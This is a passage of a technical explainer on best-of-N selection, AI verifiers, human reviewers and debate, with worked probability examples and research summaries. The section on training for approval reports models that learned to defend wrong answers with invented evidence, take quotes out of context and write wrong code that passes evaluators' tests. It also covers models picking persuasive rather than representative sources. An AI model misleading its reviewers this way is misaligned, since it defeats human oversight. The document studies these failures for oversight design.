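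When people can label some of the outputs, Ameur and colleagues recommend that they audit a random sample by default and use a panel of judges only as a supplementary check. In their simulation, three judges estimated an agent's success rate without labels. As the judges' errors became more dependent, the average error of the estimate rose from 0.009 to 0.034. With human labels for a random 10% of the runs, the average error stayed at or below 0.01.

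Human labels contain errors, so a judge's measured error rates partly reflect the annotators' mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this when the annotators' error rates are known. For example, if annotators accept 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and they approve 61% of the answers the judge selects, the true precision is (0.61 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or 60%. This assumes that annotators also accept 10% of the wrong answers the judge selects. The actual rate will be higher if answers that fool the judge also tend to fool people.

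## How much does automated screening help a human reviewer?

With automated screening, a human reviewer reads fewer wrong candidates, and those they accept are more likely to be correct. We can calculate both effects by treating the reviewer as a second verifier. As before, when the automated verifier accepts a candidate, this multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by τ/f, the verifier's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. If the reviewer also accepts it, this multiplies the odds again by the reviewer's own τ/f, provided that the two err independently among correct candidates and among wrong ones.

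Suppose 30% of candidates are correct, and the verifier is the lenient one from the earlier examples (τ = 0.9, f = 0.2). The reviewer accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones. The odds that a candidate is correct rise from 0.43 to 1.93 if it passes the verifier, and to 5.79 if the reviewer also accepts it. The table shows what happens to 100 candidates.

| Procedure | Candidates read | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Precision |
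|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 100 | 27 | 21 | 56% |
| Verifier only | 0 | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| Both, independent errors | 41 | 24.3 | 4.2 | 85% |
| Both, reviewer accepts 60% of the wrong ones that pass | 41 | 24.3 | 8.4 | 74% |

Screening cuts the reviewer's reading by more than half, but the verifier rejects three correct candidates that the reviewer never sees. The benefit is larger if the reviewer has time for only 41 candidates, because the 41 that pass screening give 24 correct acceptances, while a random 41 would give 11.

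### When the same candidates fool both

Wrong candidates that pass the verifier tend to be the more plausible ones, so the reviewer may accept more than 30% of them. If the reviewer accepts 60%, precision falls from 85% to 74% (last row).

Screening still raises the reviewer's precision if, among the candidates the reviewer would accept, the verifier passes a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones. In the last row, it passes 90% of those correct candidates and 40% of those wrong ones. Even if the reviewer accepted all 14 wrong candidates that passed, precision would be 63%, up from 56% without screening. But that is below the verifier's own 66%, so the reviewer's effort would have been wasted.

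The 60% in this example corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 between the verifier's and the reviewer's verdicts on wrong candidates. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found similar values when people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images among possible legal evidence. Over 999 images, people's correctness correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while the models correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84. These figures include genuine images, so they are only a rough guide to errors on wrong candidates.

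A human reviewer appears to add more than a second model of the same accuracy would. If a model with the reviewer's error rates took the reviewer's place, and its verdicts on wrong candidates correlated at 0.66 with the verifier's, it would accept about 90% of the wrong candidates the verifier had passed, and precision would stay at 66%.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts could catch errors planted in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 51% of the planted false positives and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. A reviewer with the same error rates would accept 90% of the correct candidates that passed screening and 49% of the wrong ones, raising precision from 66% to 78%.

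### How strict should the screen be?

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measure the reviewer's workload by the number of candidates read for each correct one that passes the verifier:

1 + (1 − p)f / (pτ)

The average number of screened candidates a reviewer must check to find a correct one is 1 divided by the verifier's precision. With the lenient verifier, it is 1.5 when 30% of candidates are correct and 23 when 1% are. At 1%, only 12% of the candidates accepted by the reviewer from the example would be correct, even with independent errors. To raise that to 90%, the reviewer could accept no more than about one in 220 of the wrong candidates that passed the verifier. Screening makes it practical to search for rare correct answers, but the final check still has to be very reliable.

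A stricter verifier gives the reviewer a list with a higher share of correct candidates but discards more correct ones. Employers face the same trade-off when they use a test to screen applicants. In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables of the share of hired applicants who would succeed, given the share of all applicants who would succeed, the share hired, and the correlation between test score and job performance. If half of all applicants would succeed and the correlation is 0.3, hiring the top half gives a success rate of 60%, and hiring the top tenth gives 71%. But out of 100 applicants, hiring the top half gets 30 of the 50 good ones, and hiring the top tenth gets seven.

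The choice between the strict and lenient verifiers depends on whether candidates or the reviewer's hours are scarcer. The strict verifier from the earlier examples (τ = 0.5, f = 0.05) passes only 18.5 of every 100 candidates, so a reviewer with time to check 41 could start from a pool of about 222. The reviewer would then accept 30 correct candidates and two wrong ones, compared with 24 and four under the lenient verifier. If the generator can't produce more candidates, or if each correct one is valuable, the lenient verifier is better because the strict one rejects half of the correct candidates.

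Nie and colleagues had the second situation in mind. They limit the share of correct proofs that the verifier may reject, then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. In their system, OSVerify, a language model looks for specific errors in the whole proof and in its parts. A second step checks whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

One test compared OSVerify with voting, which asks the same model, gpt-oss-120b, for sixteen verdicts on each proof and rejects the proofs with the most votes against them. When each method could reject at most 5% of correct proofs, voting rejected 36% of the wrong proofs on a set of research-level problems, and OSVerify rejected 58%. If one proof in ten were correct, a reviewer would read ten proofs for each correct one without screening, about seven with voting and about five with OSVerify. These figures are somewhat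 optimistic because the rejection thresholds were chosen on the same proofs used for the test.

### One winner, a short list or a sample of rejects

Best-of-N normally gives the reviewer one candidate per task. If the reviewer rejects it, the task has no answer, even if the generator wrote a correct one. In the triangle example, the top-scoring candidate was wrong but the next three were right, so showing the reviewer the top two would have been enough.

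The table shows the effect of longer lists for the lenient verifier and the reviewer with independent errors. The reviewer reads candidates that passed the verifier, in random order, and stops at the first acceptable one.

| Candidates on the list | Accepts a correct one | Accepts a wrong one | Accepts none | Average number read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 10% | 30% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 77% | 13% | 9% | 1.3 |
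| 3 | 83% | 14% | 3% | 1.4 |

A list of three candidates takes little extra work to review because the reviewer seldom reads all of it. The gain will be smaller in practice if the candidates for a task tend to contain the same mistake. Even then, a reviewer who sees two different answers knows that at least one is wrong, and wouldn't learn this from seeing only the winner.

Short lists are most useful when the verifier is poor at identifying the single best candidate. *Time to REFLECT* found this weakness in judges scoring verified runs by AI research agents and flawed copies of those runs, each with one step or passage changed. The best judges scored the original higher than the flawed copy for 46% of reasoning flaws, 55% of tool-use flaws and 48% of flaws in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so the judges didn't necessarily prefer the flawed copy in the remaining cases.

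Accuracy dropped further when judges chose from a whole set, with the largest drop for full records of the agents' work and a smaller one for final reports. A reviewer who saw only the winner would therefore often get a flawed run when a better one was available. The test is harder than most real selection because the candidates differed only in the planted flaws.

For flaws in reasoning, scoring one step at a time raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on single pairs from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. Step-by-step scores also show a reviewer where to look in a long record.

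Neither a winner nor a short list shows how many correct candidates the verifier rejects. To find out, the reviewer has to read some of the rejects. Lawyers do this when they use software to find relevant documents for a lawsuit. They draw a random sample from the documents the software has set aside, and call the share that turns out to be relevant the elusion rate. If K correct candidates passed, R candidates were rejects and the elusion rate is e, then

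true positive rate = K / (K + eR)

With 1,000 candidates in the running example, K is 270, R is 590 and e is 5.1%, which gives the correct rate of 0.9. A low elusion rate can be misleading when correct candidates are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are correct, and the verifier rejects half of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. The elusion rate is then only 0.6%, even though half of the correct candidates are lost.

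The reviewer's own mistakes can also distort the estimate. A random sample of 59 of the 590 rejects would contain about three correct candidates and 56 wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts 30% of wrong candidates would accept about 20 of the 59, and the verifier would seem to have missed about seven times as many correct candidates as it really did. Any reject that the reviewer accepts therefore needs a second, more careful check.

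### Screening proofs for experts

Several groups have used AI verifiers to decide which machine-written proofs mathematicians should read. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues extracted about 3,800 open problems from research papers, including 420 from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science (*Bolzano*, 2026). An, Ye and colleagues asked seven experts for unsolved problems from their own research (*QED*, 2026).

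| Study | Attempts | Passed the screen | Correct after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 | 212 | 63 of the 200 that experts could grade |
| Zámečník and colleagues, all problems | 3,800 | 485 | 214 (mostly estimated) |
| Zámečník and colleagues, STOC 2026 | 420 | 41 | 4 confirmed |
| An and colleagues | 214 | 17 | 17 |

In the Erdős study, screening cut the experts' reading by 70%, but more than two-thirds of the answers they graded were wrong. Only 13 of the 63 technically correct answers were meaningful solutions to the intended problem. Five of those 13 seemed new, and eight matched solutions already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) later counted four problems that the system had solved by itself.

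These counts narrow down the verifier's false positive rate more than its miss rate. If the verifier passed 90% of the technically correct answers, about 70 of the 700 were correct, and its false positive rate was about 22%. If it passed only half of them, 126 were correct, and its false positive rate was about 24%. The two cases look almost the same to the experts, but in the second the verifier rejected 63 correct answers instead of seven. Distinguishing the cases would require checking a sample of the 488 rejected answers.

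The Bolzano counts are harder to interpret because language models helped produce most of the estimates of how many problems the system solved, so those estimates may repeat the verifier's mistakes. For STOC 2026, the team counted only the four results that it had checked carefully and the source papers' authors had confirmed, so 4 out of 41 is a minimum. For two of the four, the authors reviewed only the main idea. The team did not systematically review the outputs the system hadn't flagged.

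QED's verifier did much better, although the same model, GPT-5.5, wrote and checked the proofs. An and colleagues had found in earlier attempts that a model often missed flaws in its own proofs, even in a separate session, so they split the check into parts. The final system compares the problem statement word by word with the original, looks up each citation, and goes through the argument step by step. It also requires the prover to mark the most original steps, because models tended to write out routine steps at length and pass over the hard ones.

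QED's reported false positive rate of 0 out of 17 is, in the terms used here, a precision of 17 out of 17. With so few proofs, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 16% among accepted proofs. QED solved only five of its 18 projects, so several of the 17 proofs probably addressed the same problem, which weakens the evidence further. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) had a similar result in theoretical computer science. One of its authors checked ten proofs that a verifier had accepted and found all ten correct, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

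A common failure in these projects was a sound proof of the wrong statement. A model may add an assumption, prove a special case or misread the question. If the verifier works from the same misreading, it will accept the proof. Reviewers can save time by comparing the proved statement with the original problem before they read the argument.

### Experts disagree and miss errors too

Expert review is expensive and doesn't always settle whether a proof is correct. In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research problems, two or three experts refereed each of 39 AI-written solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total number of referees at thirty. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later built a benchmark from the referees' reports. It left out one of the four AI systems because that system's proofs had so many errors, and kept only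 the solutions on which the referees agreed. Of the roughly 30 solutions by the other three systems, 16 remained, of which 13 were flawed and three were correct.

Verifiers can also find errors that people have missed. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints by OpenAI and found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main results held after corrections. In a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years, OSVerify found a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of AI review had missed. A reviewer may therefore want the verifier's list of suspected errors even for candidates that pass.

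*FrontierMath Erdős* accepts only solutions that a proof checker can verify, so people need to check only the formal statements, not the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the benchmark's 68 open problems.

### Should the reviewer see the verifier's comments?

Showing the reviewer what the verifier found can speed up the search for errors, but it can also make the reviewer miss the same errors as the verifier. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of short programs with planted problems. Some started from a review by GPT-4, and others started without one.

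The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 flagged and commented mostly on the places it had flagged. They found more minor problems than developers who worked alone, but no more serious ones. They also saved no time, even when the supplied review listed every planted problem, because they still had to understand and check each comment. GPT-4 is an old model, and a better one would find more of the serious issues. But the developers' habit of looking where the model flagged problems would then matter more for the errors it still missed.

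McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had better results in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticize code. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors who worked alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

OpenAI also used CriticGPT to recheck answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the model claimed to find a problem, a person who reviewed the claim substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. In a separate check without the model's comments, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of these answers. The model therefore helped people find answers worth rechecking, although about three in four of the claims they reviewed did not lead to a much lower rating. The comparison may overstate the model's value because people in the first group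 had read its criticism before choosing a rating.

People graded the 228 entries to the Ramanujan Challenge, a set of number theory problems, with the help of AI summaries that listed possible errors. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) gave similar summaries to AI graders. With the summaries, the AI graders accepted a proof that people had not accepted in 4.9% of verdicts on written proofs, down from 7.1%. But they were harsher than people in 18.0% of verdicts, up from 13.9%, so overall agreement did not improve. The human graders had read AI summaries too, so their verdicts are not an independent standard.

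Hiding the verifier's comments until the reviewer has reached a verdict can keep the stages independent. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference for papers written by AI, where experts reviewed 79 papers without access to the AI reviews. The organizers combined the two sets of reviews afterward.

Another way to help a reviewer is to show them the AI's evidence but not its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini, which people and an AI fact-checker rated as accurate or inaccurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences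 and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

When the raters could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing them its verdict and confidence as well made them rely on it too much. As the raters gained experience, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them toward an answer made them less accurate.

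## Does choosing the most convincing evidence mislead the reviewer?

Evidence chosen for being the most convincing misleads a reviewer when it is used to support a conclusion fixed in advance and the reviewer mistakes it for a fair sample. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters did better when they could read the evidence an AI had found, but that AI had no assigned answer to defend.

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether a drug works, and a model has found ten trial reports. If a verifier scores the reports for soundness, it keeps the best-run trial whatever the result, and the earlier best-of-N formulas apply. But if it scores them for how strongly they support the drug, the reviewer learns little from the favorable report it keeps, because the luckiest of ten trials may look good even if the drug is useless.

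### How selection weakens an argument

Suppose a single argument for a claim convinces the reviewer with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the reviewer is 2.5 times as likely to be convinced when the claim is true. Now suppose a model writes N independent arguments, and a verifier that can predict the reviewer's reaction picks the most convincing one.

1. The reviewer stays unconvinced only if all N arguments fail, which has probability 0.5^N for a true claim and 0.8^N for a false one.
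2. The best argument therefore convinces with probability 1 − 0.5^N if the claim is true and 1 − 0.8^N if it is false.
3. For N = 10, these probabilities are 0.999 and 0.893, and their ratio is only 1.12.

The table assumes that half of all claims are true. In the last column, the reviewer accepts the claim if convinced and rejects it otherwise.

| N | Convinced, if true | Convinced, if false | Ratio | Chance that a convincing claim is true | Correct verdicts |
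|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.50 | 71% | 65% |
| 2 | 75% | 36% | 2.08 | 68% | 70% |
| 4 | 94% | 59% | 1.59 | 61% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 89% | 1.12 | 53% | 55% |

A little selection helps here, because a second attempt produces a convincing argument for many true claims whose first argument was weak. By N = 5 that benefit is gone, and at N = 10 the reviewer accepts nearly everything. A reviewer who doesn't know about the selection will also be too confident, believing a convincing claim is 71% likely to be true when the real figure is 53%.

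As N grows, failure to convince the reviewer becomes stronger evidence that the claim is false. If even the best of ten arguments doesn't convince the reviewer, the chance that the claim is true is below 1%.

### If the reviewer knows N

A reviewer who knows that an argument is the best of ten can set a higher standard for accepting it. This helps only if arguments differ in strength by degrees. Suppose strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and arguments for true claims are on average 0.84 stronger than arguments for false ones. A reviewer who accepts any argument at least 0.84 above the average for false claims accepts 50% of arguments for true claims and 20% of arguments for false ones, the same rates as before.

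If the reviewer keeps that bar when judging the most persuasive of ten arguments, 55% of verdicts are correct. Raising the bar to 1.85 increases this to 77%, compared with 66% for one random argument judged with the best possible bar. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore helps here, as long as the reviewer raises the bar to account for it.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) identifies when selection helps or hurts an evaluator who knows that a biased party has shown the highest of N observations. In the model, each observation is the unknown quantity plus an independent error with cumulative distribution function F. A larger N always helps the evaluator if −ln F is log-concave, as it is for normal errors, and always hurts if −ln F is log-convex, as it is for exponential errors.

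Selecting the highest observation can make the evidence more or less precise, depending on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten has a standard deviation of 0.59, so selection makes the evidence more precise once the evaluator corrects for the upward shift. If they are exponential with the same standard deviation, the highest of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24, so the evidence is less precise even after that correction.

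With exponential errors, choosing the best of N arguments makes even a reviewer who knows N less accurate. Suppose arguments for true claims are 0.92 stronger, which again allows rates of 50% and 20%. With one random argument and the best possible bar, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, because 60% of arguments for false claims are weaker than any argument for a true claim could be. The best of ten is almost never that weak, so accuracy falls to 67%.

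Whether selection helps the reviewer also depends on the rule used. Di Tillio and colleagues show that, when errors are normally distributed, showing evaluators the highest of N helps them, but discarding everything below a fixed cutoff harms them. So a system that shows the reviewer a random argument above some level of persuasiveness doesn't have the same benefit.

It is easy to tell the reviewer what N is if the system logs every draw. A model's own report of how many arguments it tried is less reliable, since a model trying to persuade the reviewer benefits from understating the number. The reviewer also has to know roughly how strong the best of ten arguments for a false claim would be, which takes experience with claims whose truth later becomes known.

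People don't seem to learn such corrections without feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they trusted models with a helpful record 67% of the time and models with an unhelpful record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful models persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%.

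Jones and colleagues also found only limited evidence that true answers were easier to argue for. The advantage appeared only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. The ratio of 2.5 in the example may therefore be too high for some questions. If the ratio starts near 1, there is little information for selection to remove.

### Showing more than the winner

Showing the reviewer a random argument alongside the best one restores most of what selection removed. Suppose the reviewer in the original example also reads one of the ten arguments, picked at random. If the random argument convinces the reviewer, the chance that the claim is true is 71%, the same as without selection. If only the best one does, the chance is 42%. A reviewer who follows the random argument is right 65% of the time instead of 55%.

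Reporting how many of the ten arguments were convincing is better still. On average, five would convince the reviewer if the claim is true and two if it is false. Accepting claims with at least four convincing arguments gives 85% correct verdicts. The reviewer would have to read all ten arguments to get this count. A judge could estimate it instead, but the estimate would be affected by any errors the judge shares with the generator.

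The remaining option is to select evidence for both sides. Suppose arguments against the claim are stronger by the same 0.84 when it is false, and the reviewer sides with the stronger argument. The table compares the options when strengths are normally distributed.

| What the reviewer reads | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One random argument for the claim | 66% |
| Best of ten for the claim, bar left at 0.84 | 55% |
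| Best of ten for the claim, bar raised to 1.85 | 77% |
| One random argument for each side | 72% |
| Best of ten for each side | 85% |

When two sides argue, the reviewer doesn't need to know N. Selection makes both sides' arguments more convincing by the same average amount, so this increase cancels when the reviewer compares them. The side arguing for the truth keeps its advantage, which is easier to see when the best arguments vary less in how convincing they are.

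Choosing the most convincing evidence works only if both sides get the same effort. If the side for the claim shows the most convincing of its ten arguments and the side against shows one random argument, the reviewer recognizes only about 28% of false claims.

It also requires the reviewer to compare how strong the arguments are. If each argument either convinces or doesn't, as in the first example, both sides will have a convincing argument among their ten 89% of the time, and the reviewer then has to guess. Overall accuracy is still 55%. Adding the second side turns confident mistakes into indecision, which may be useful if the reviewer can then ask for more evidence.

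Di Tillio and colleagues consider another two-sided rule, based on lawyers' right to strike jurors. Each side removes the items least favorable to it. With eleven arguments for the claim and five strikes per side, only the median argument would remain, and the reviewer in the normal example would be right 87% of the time.

### Early systems that selected sourced answers

Two systems from 2021 and 2022 used best-of-N to choose answers that came with evidence. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write an answer from them. People compared pairs of these answers, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. The largest system sampled 64 answers per question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

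People preferred the selected answers to unselected ones from the same model 68% of the time, to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. These figures measure preference, so either more accurate or more persuasive answers could raise them.

Nakano and colleagues recognized that using references to help people judge an answer without researching the subject themselves also rewards a model for picking references that look convincing instead of ones that fairly represent the evidence. When asked whether a wish made after a dream would succeed, WebGPT quoted an unreliable source and answered that thought can make wishes come true. The researchers suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

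*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that sent each question to Google Search, generated several answers with quotations and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The system could restrict the generator to exact quotations from the retrieved pages to prevent invented ones. People rated the answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of factual questions and 67% of requests for explanations. When GopherCite declined the lowest-scoring third of questions, those shares rose to 90% and 80%.

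An exact quotation can support a false answer. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and concluded that claims with supporting evidence are not always true. GopherCite treated every page the search engine returned as trustworthy, and it could pick misleading passages even from authoritative pages.

### When persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

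*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested best-of-N selection for persuasiveness. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debating models could read and the judges could not. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. In a debate, two copies of a model defended opposite answers for three rounds. In the comparison condition, consultancy, one model defended an assigned answer, which was right half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

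At each turn the model wrote up to 32 arguments, and a preference model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive one. A tool marked quotations that matched the story exactly, and judges had instructions to trust only those. The table gives accuracy with the best of 16 arguments.

| | Question only | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

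Model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This matches the calculations above, where selection for one side lowers accuracy if the reviewer doesn't adjust, and equal selection for both sides raises it. Khan and colleagues measured the effect of persuasiveness only with model judges, but human judges also did better with debate than with a consultant.

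Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the same judge raised accuracy by 4 points in debates and lowered it by up to half a point with consultants. This fits the earlier finding that voting amplifies whichever verdict the judge already tends to give.

Verified quotations helped in both conditions. Accuracy fell when the models could argue but not quote, because those defending wrong answers could lie more easily. It was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments helped the models defending wrong answers.

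In debates, people mostly erred because the model with the right answer chose its quotations poorly. With consultants, their most common mistake was failing to get a consultant with the wrong answer to reveal the key quotations. Every quotation the reader saw could be genuine and the answer still wrong, because the passage that would have settled the question was missing.

### Does this hold without a hidden text?

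Debate has had less effect where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

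The direction of the effect agrees with Khan and colleagues, but the 16-point gain is less impressive than it sounds because the debate group started below chance and ended not far above it. Among model judges, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be random variation.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate useful when people judged true and false claims about COVID-19 without seeing the underlying articles. The two sides may not need to answer each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a "double consultancy", in which the judge sees separate cases for both answers, and notes that an earlier study found this to be the strongest alternative to debate among those it tested.

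Two-sided selection can fail if both debaters share a misconception. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If both debaters are copies of a model that believes the wrong answer, the debater defending that answer may have the advantage, and choosing each side's best argument from a larger set would then make that advantage more decisive.

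### When training on approval raised approval alone

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards meant to imitate human approval. The models either answered questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer, or wrote programs. People then assessed outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per answer or ten per program.

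Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, and took real passages out of context. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly more time on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

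However, the training on stories gave the models little chance to learn the truth. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The model in training saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. It could still raise its reward with answers that sounded right, but it seldom had the information to find the correct ones.

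Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a few other changes, such as having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer declined. They didn't test which of the other changes prevented the decline, and they didn't repeat the tests with people. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

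The people in the story experiment had the full text and still accepted about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers after it was trained. This is good evidence that people reviewing under time pressure can accept persuasive errors, but weaker evidence that standard training produces such errors.

### Why persuasion helped in one experiment and not in the other

The presence of an opponent is probably the most important difference. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, consultants argued unopposed. They had the full story and the same quotation tool as the debaters, yet selecting their most persuasive arguments lowered accuracy. The models trained by Wen and colleagues also had no opponent to point out an invented statistic or supply the missing passage.

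Access to the facts also matters. The result in the normal example depends on arguments for true claims being 0.84 stronger. A debater who has read the story can gain such an advantage by finding better quotations for the right answer. A model that has seen only the first few paragraphs can't, so training makes its right and wrong answers about equally persuasive. Without an advantage for the truth, adding an opponent wouldn't help either.

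### Checking evidence one claim at a time

A verifier can check the separate claims in an answer instead of judging whether the whole answer is convincing. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach when the whole answer can't be checked reliably but some of its parts can. Suppose three candidates describe a medical scan as a CT of the left lung, a CT of the right lung and an MRI of the left lung. If a check finds that the scan shows the left lung, that supports the first and third candidates and counts against the second.

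The method works in four steps:

1. Draw the candidates and rank them by how often each answer occurs.
2. List the claims they contain, and record whether each candidate asserts a claim, denies it or doesn't address it.
3. Choose the check with the largest expected improvement in the score of the top candidate per unit of cost. A claim that all the leading candidates share is seldom worth checking, because the result would move them together.
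4. Update the scores of every candidate the result bears on, and repeat until the budget runs out or no check seems worthwhile.

In the best case, which is rare with real candidates, 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no facts. Six reliable checks, one per fact, then identify the right candidate, while checking whole candidates takes 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of success.

The gains in practice were small. Zhang, Fang and colleagues sampled sixteen answers to each of about 24,000 questions about medical images, from four collections, and had a larger model from the same family check them. Accuracy was 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points higher than when taking the most common answer, and in two of the collections the difference could have been chance. The estimates may also be too high, because the researchers used the test questions to set the weight of each kind of check.

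Most of the checks were poor. When the larger model checked single claims, candidates it supported were at most 8 percentage points more likely to be correct than those it contradicted. For judgments of whole answers, the difference was 22 to 43 points, so breaking answers into parts didn't make them easier to verify in this experiment. In one check on pathology images, supported candidates were 45 points less likely to be correct than contradicted ones.

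The other limit was coverage, meaning whether any candidate was correct. In the hardest collection, the most common answer was wrong on 1,333 questions, and on 706 of those all sixteen candidates were wrong.

Even perfect checks of single claims can't detect evidence that nobody mentions. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of a positive result in each trial, and researchers run twenty trials. The chance of at least one positive result is 64%. If one trial is positive, a model defending the drug can report it accurately, with an exact quotation and a correct citation, and every claim in its answer will pass. The answer is still misleading because it omits the other nineteen trials.

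Best-of-Evidence can miss such omissions because its claims come from the candidates or from a fixed list of questions about the image. If all sixteen answers overlook the same abnormality and the list doesn't cover it, Best-of-Evidence won't check for it. A separate search for evidence against the answer, given the same effort as the search in its favor, is more likely to find what is missing. The reviewer should also see how many relevant trials each search found, since a single positive result is weaker evidence when it comes from one of twenty trials than when it comes from the only trial.
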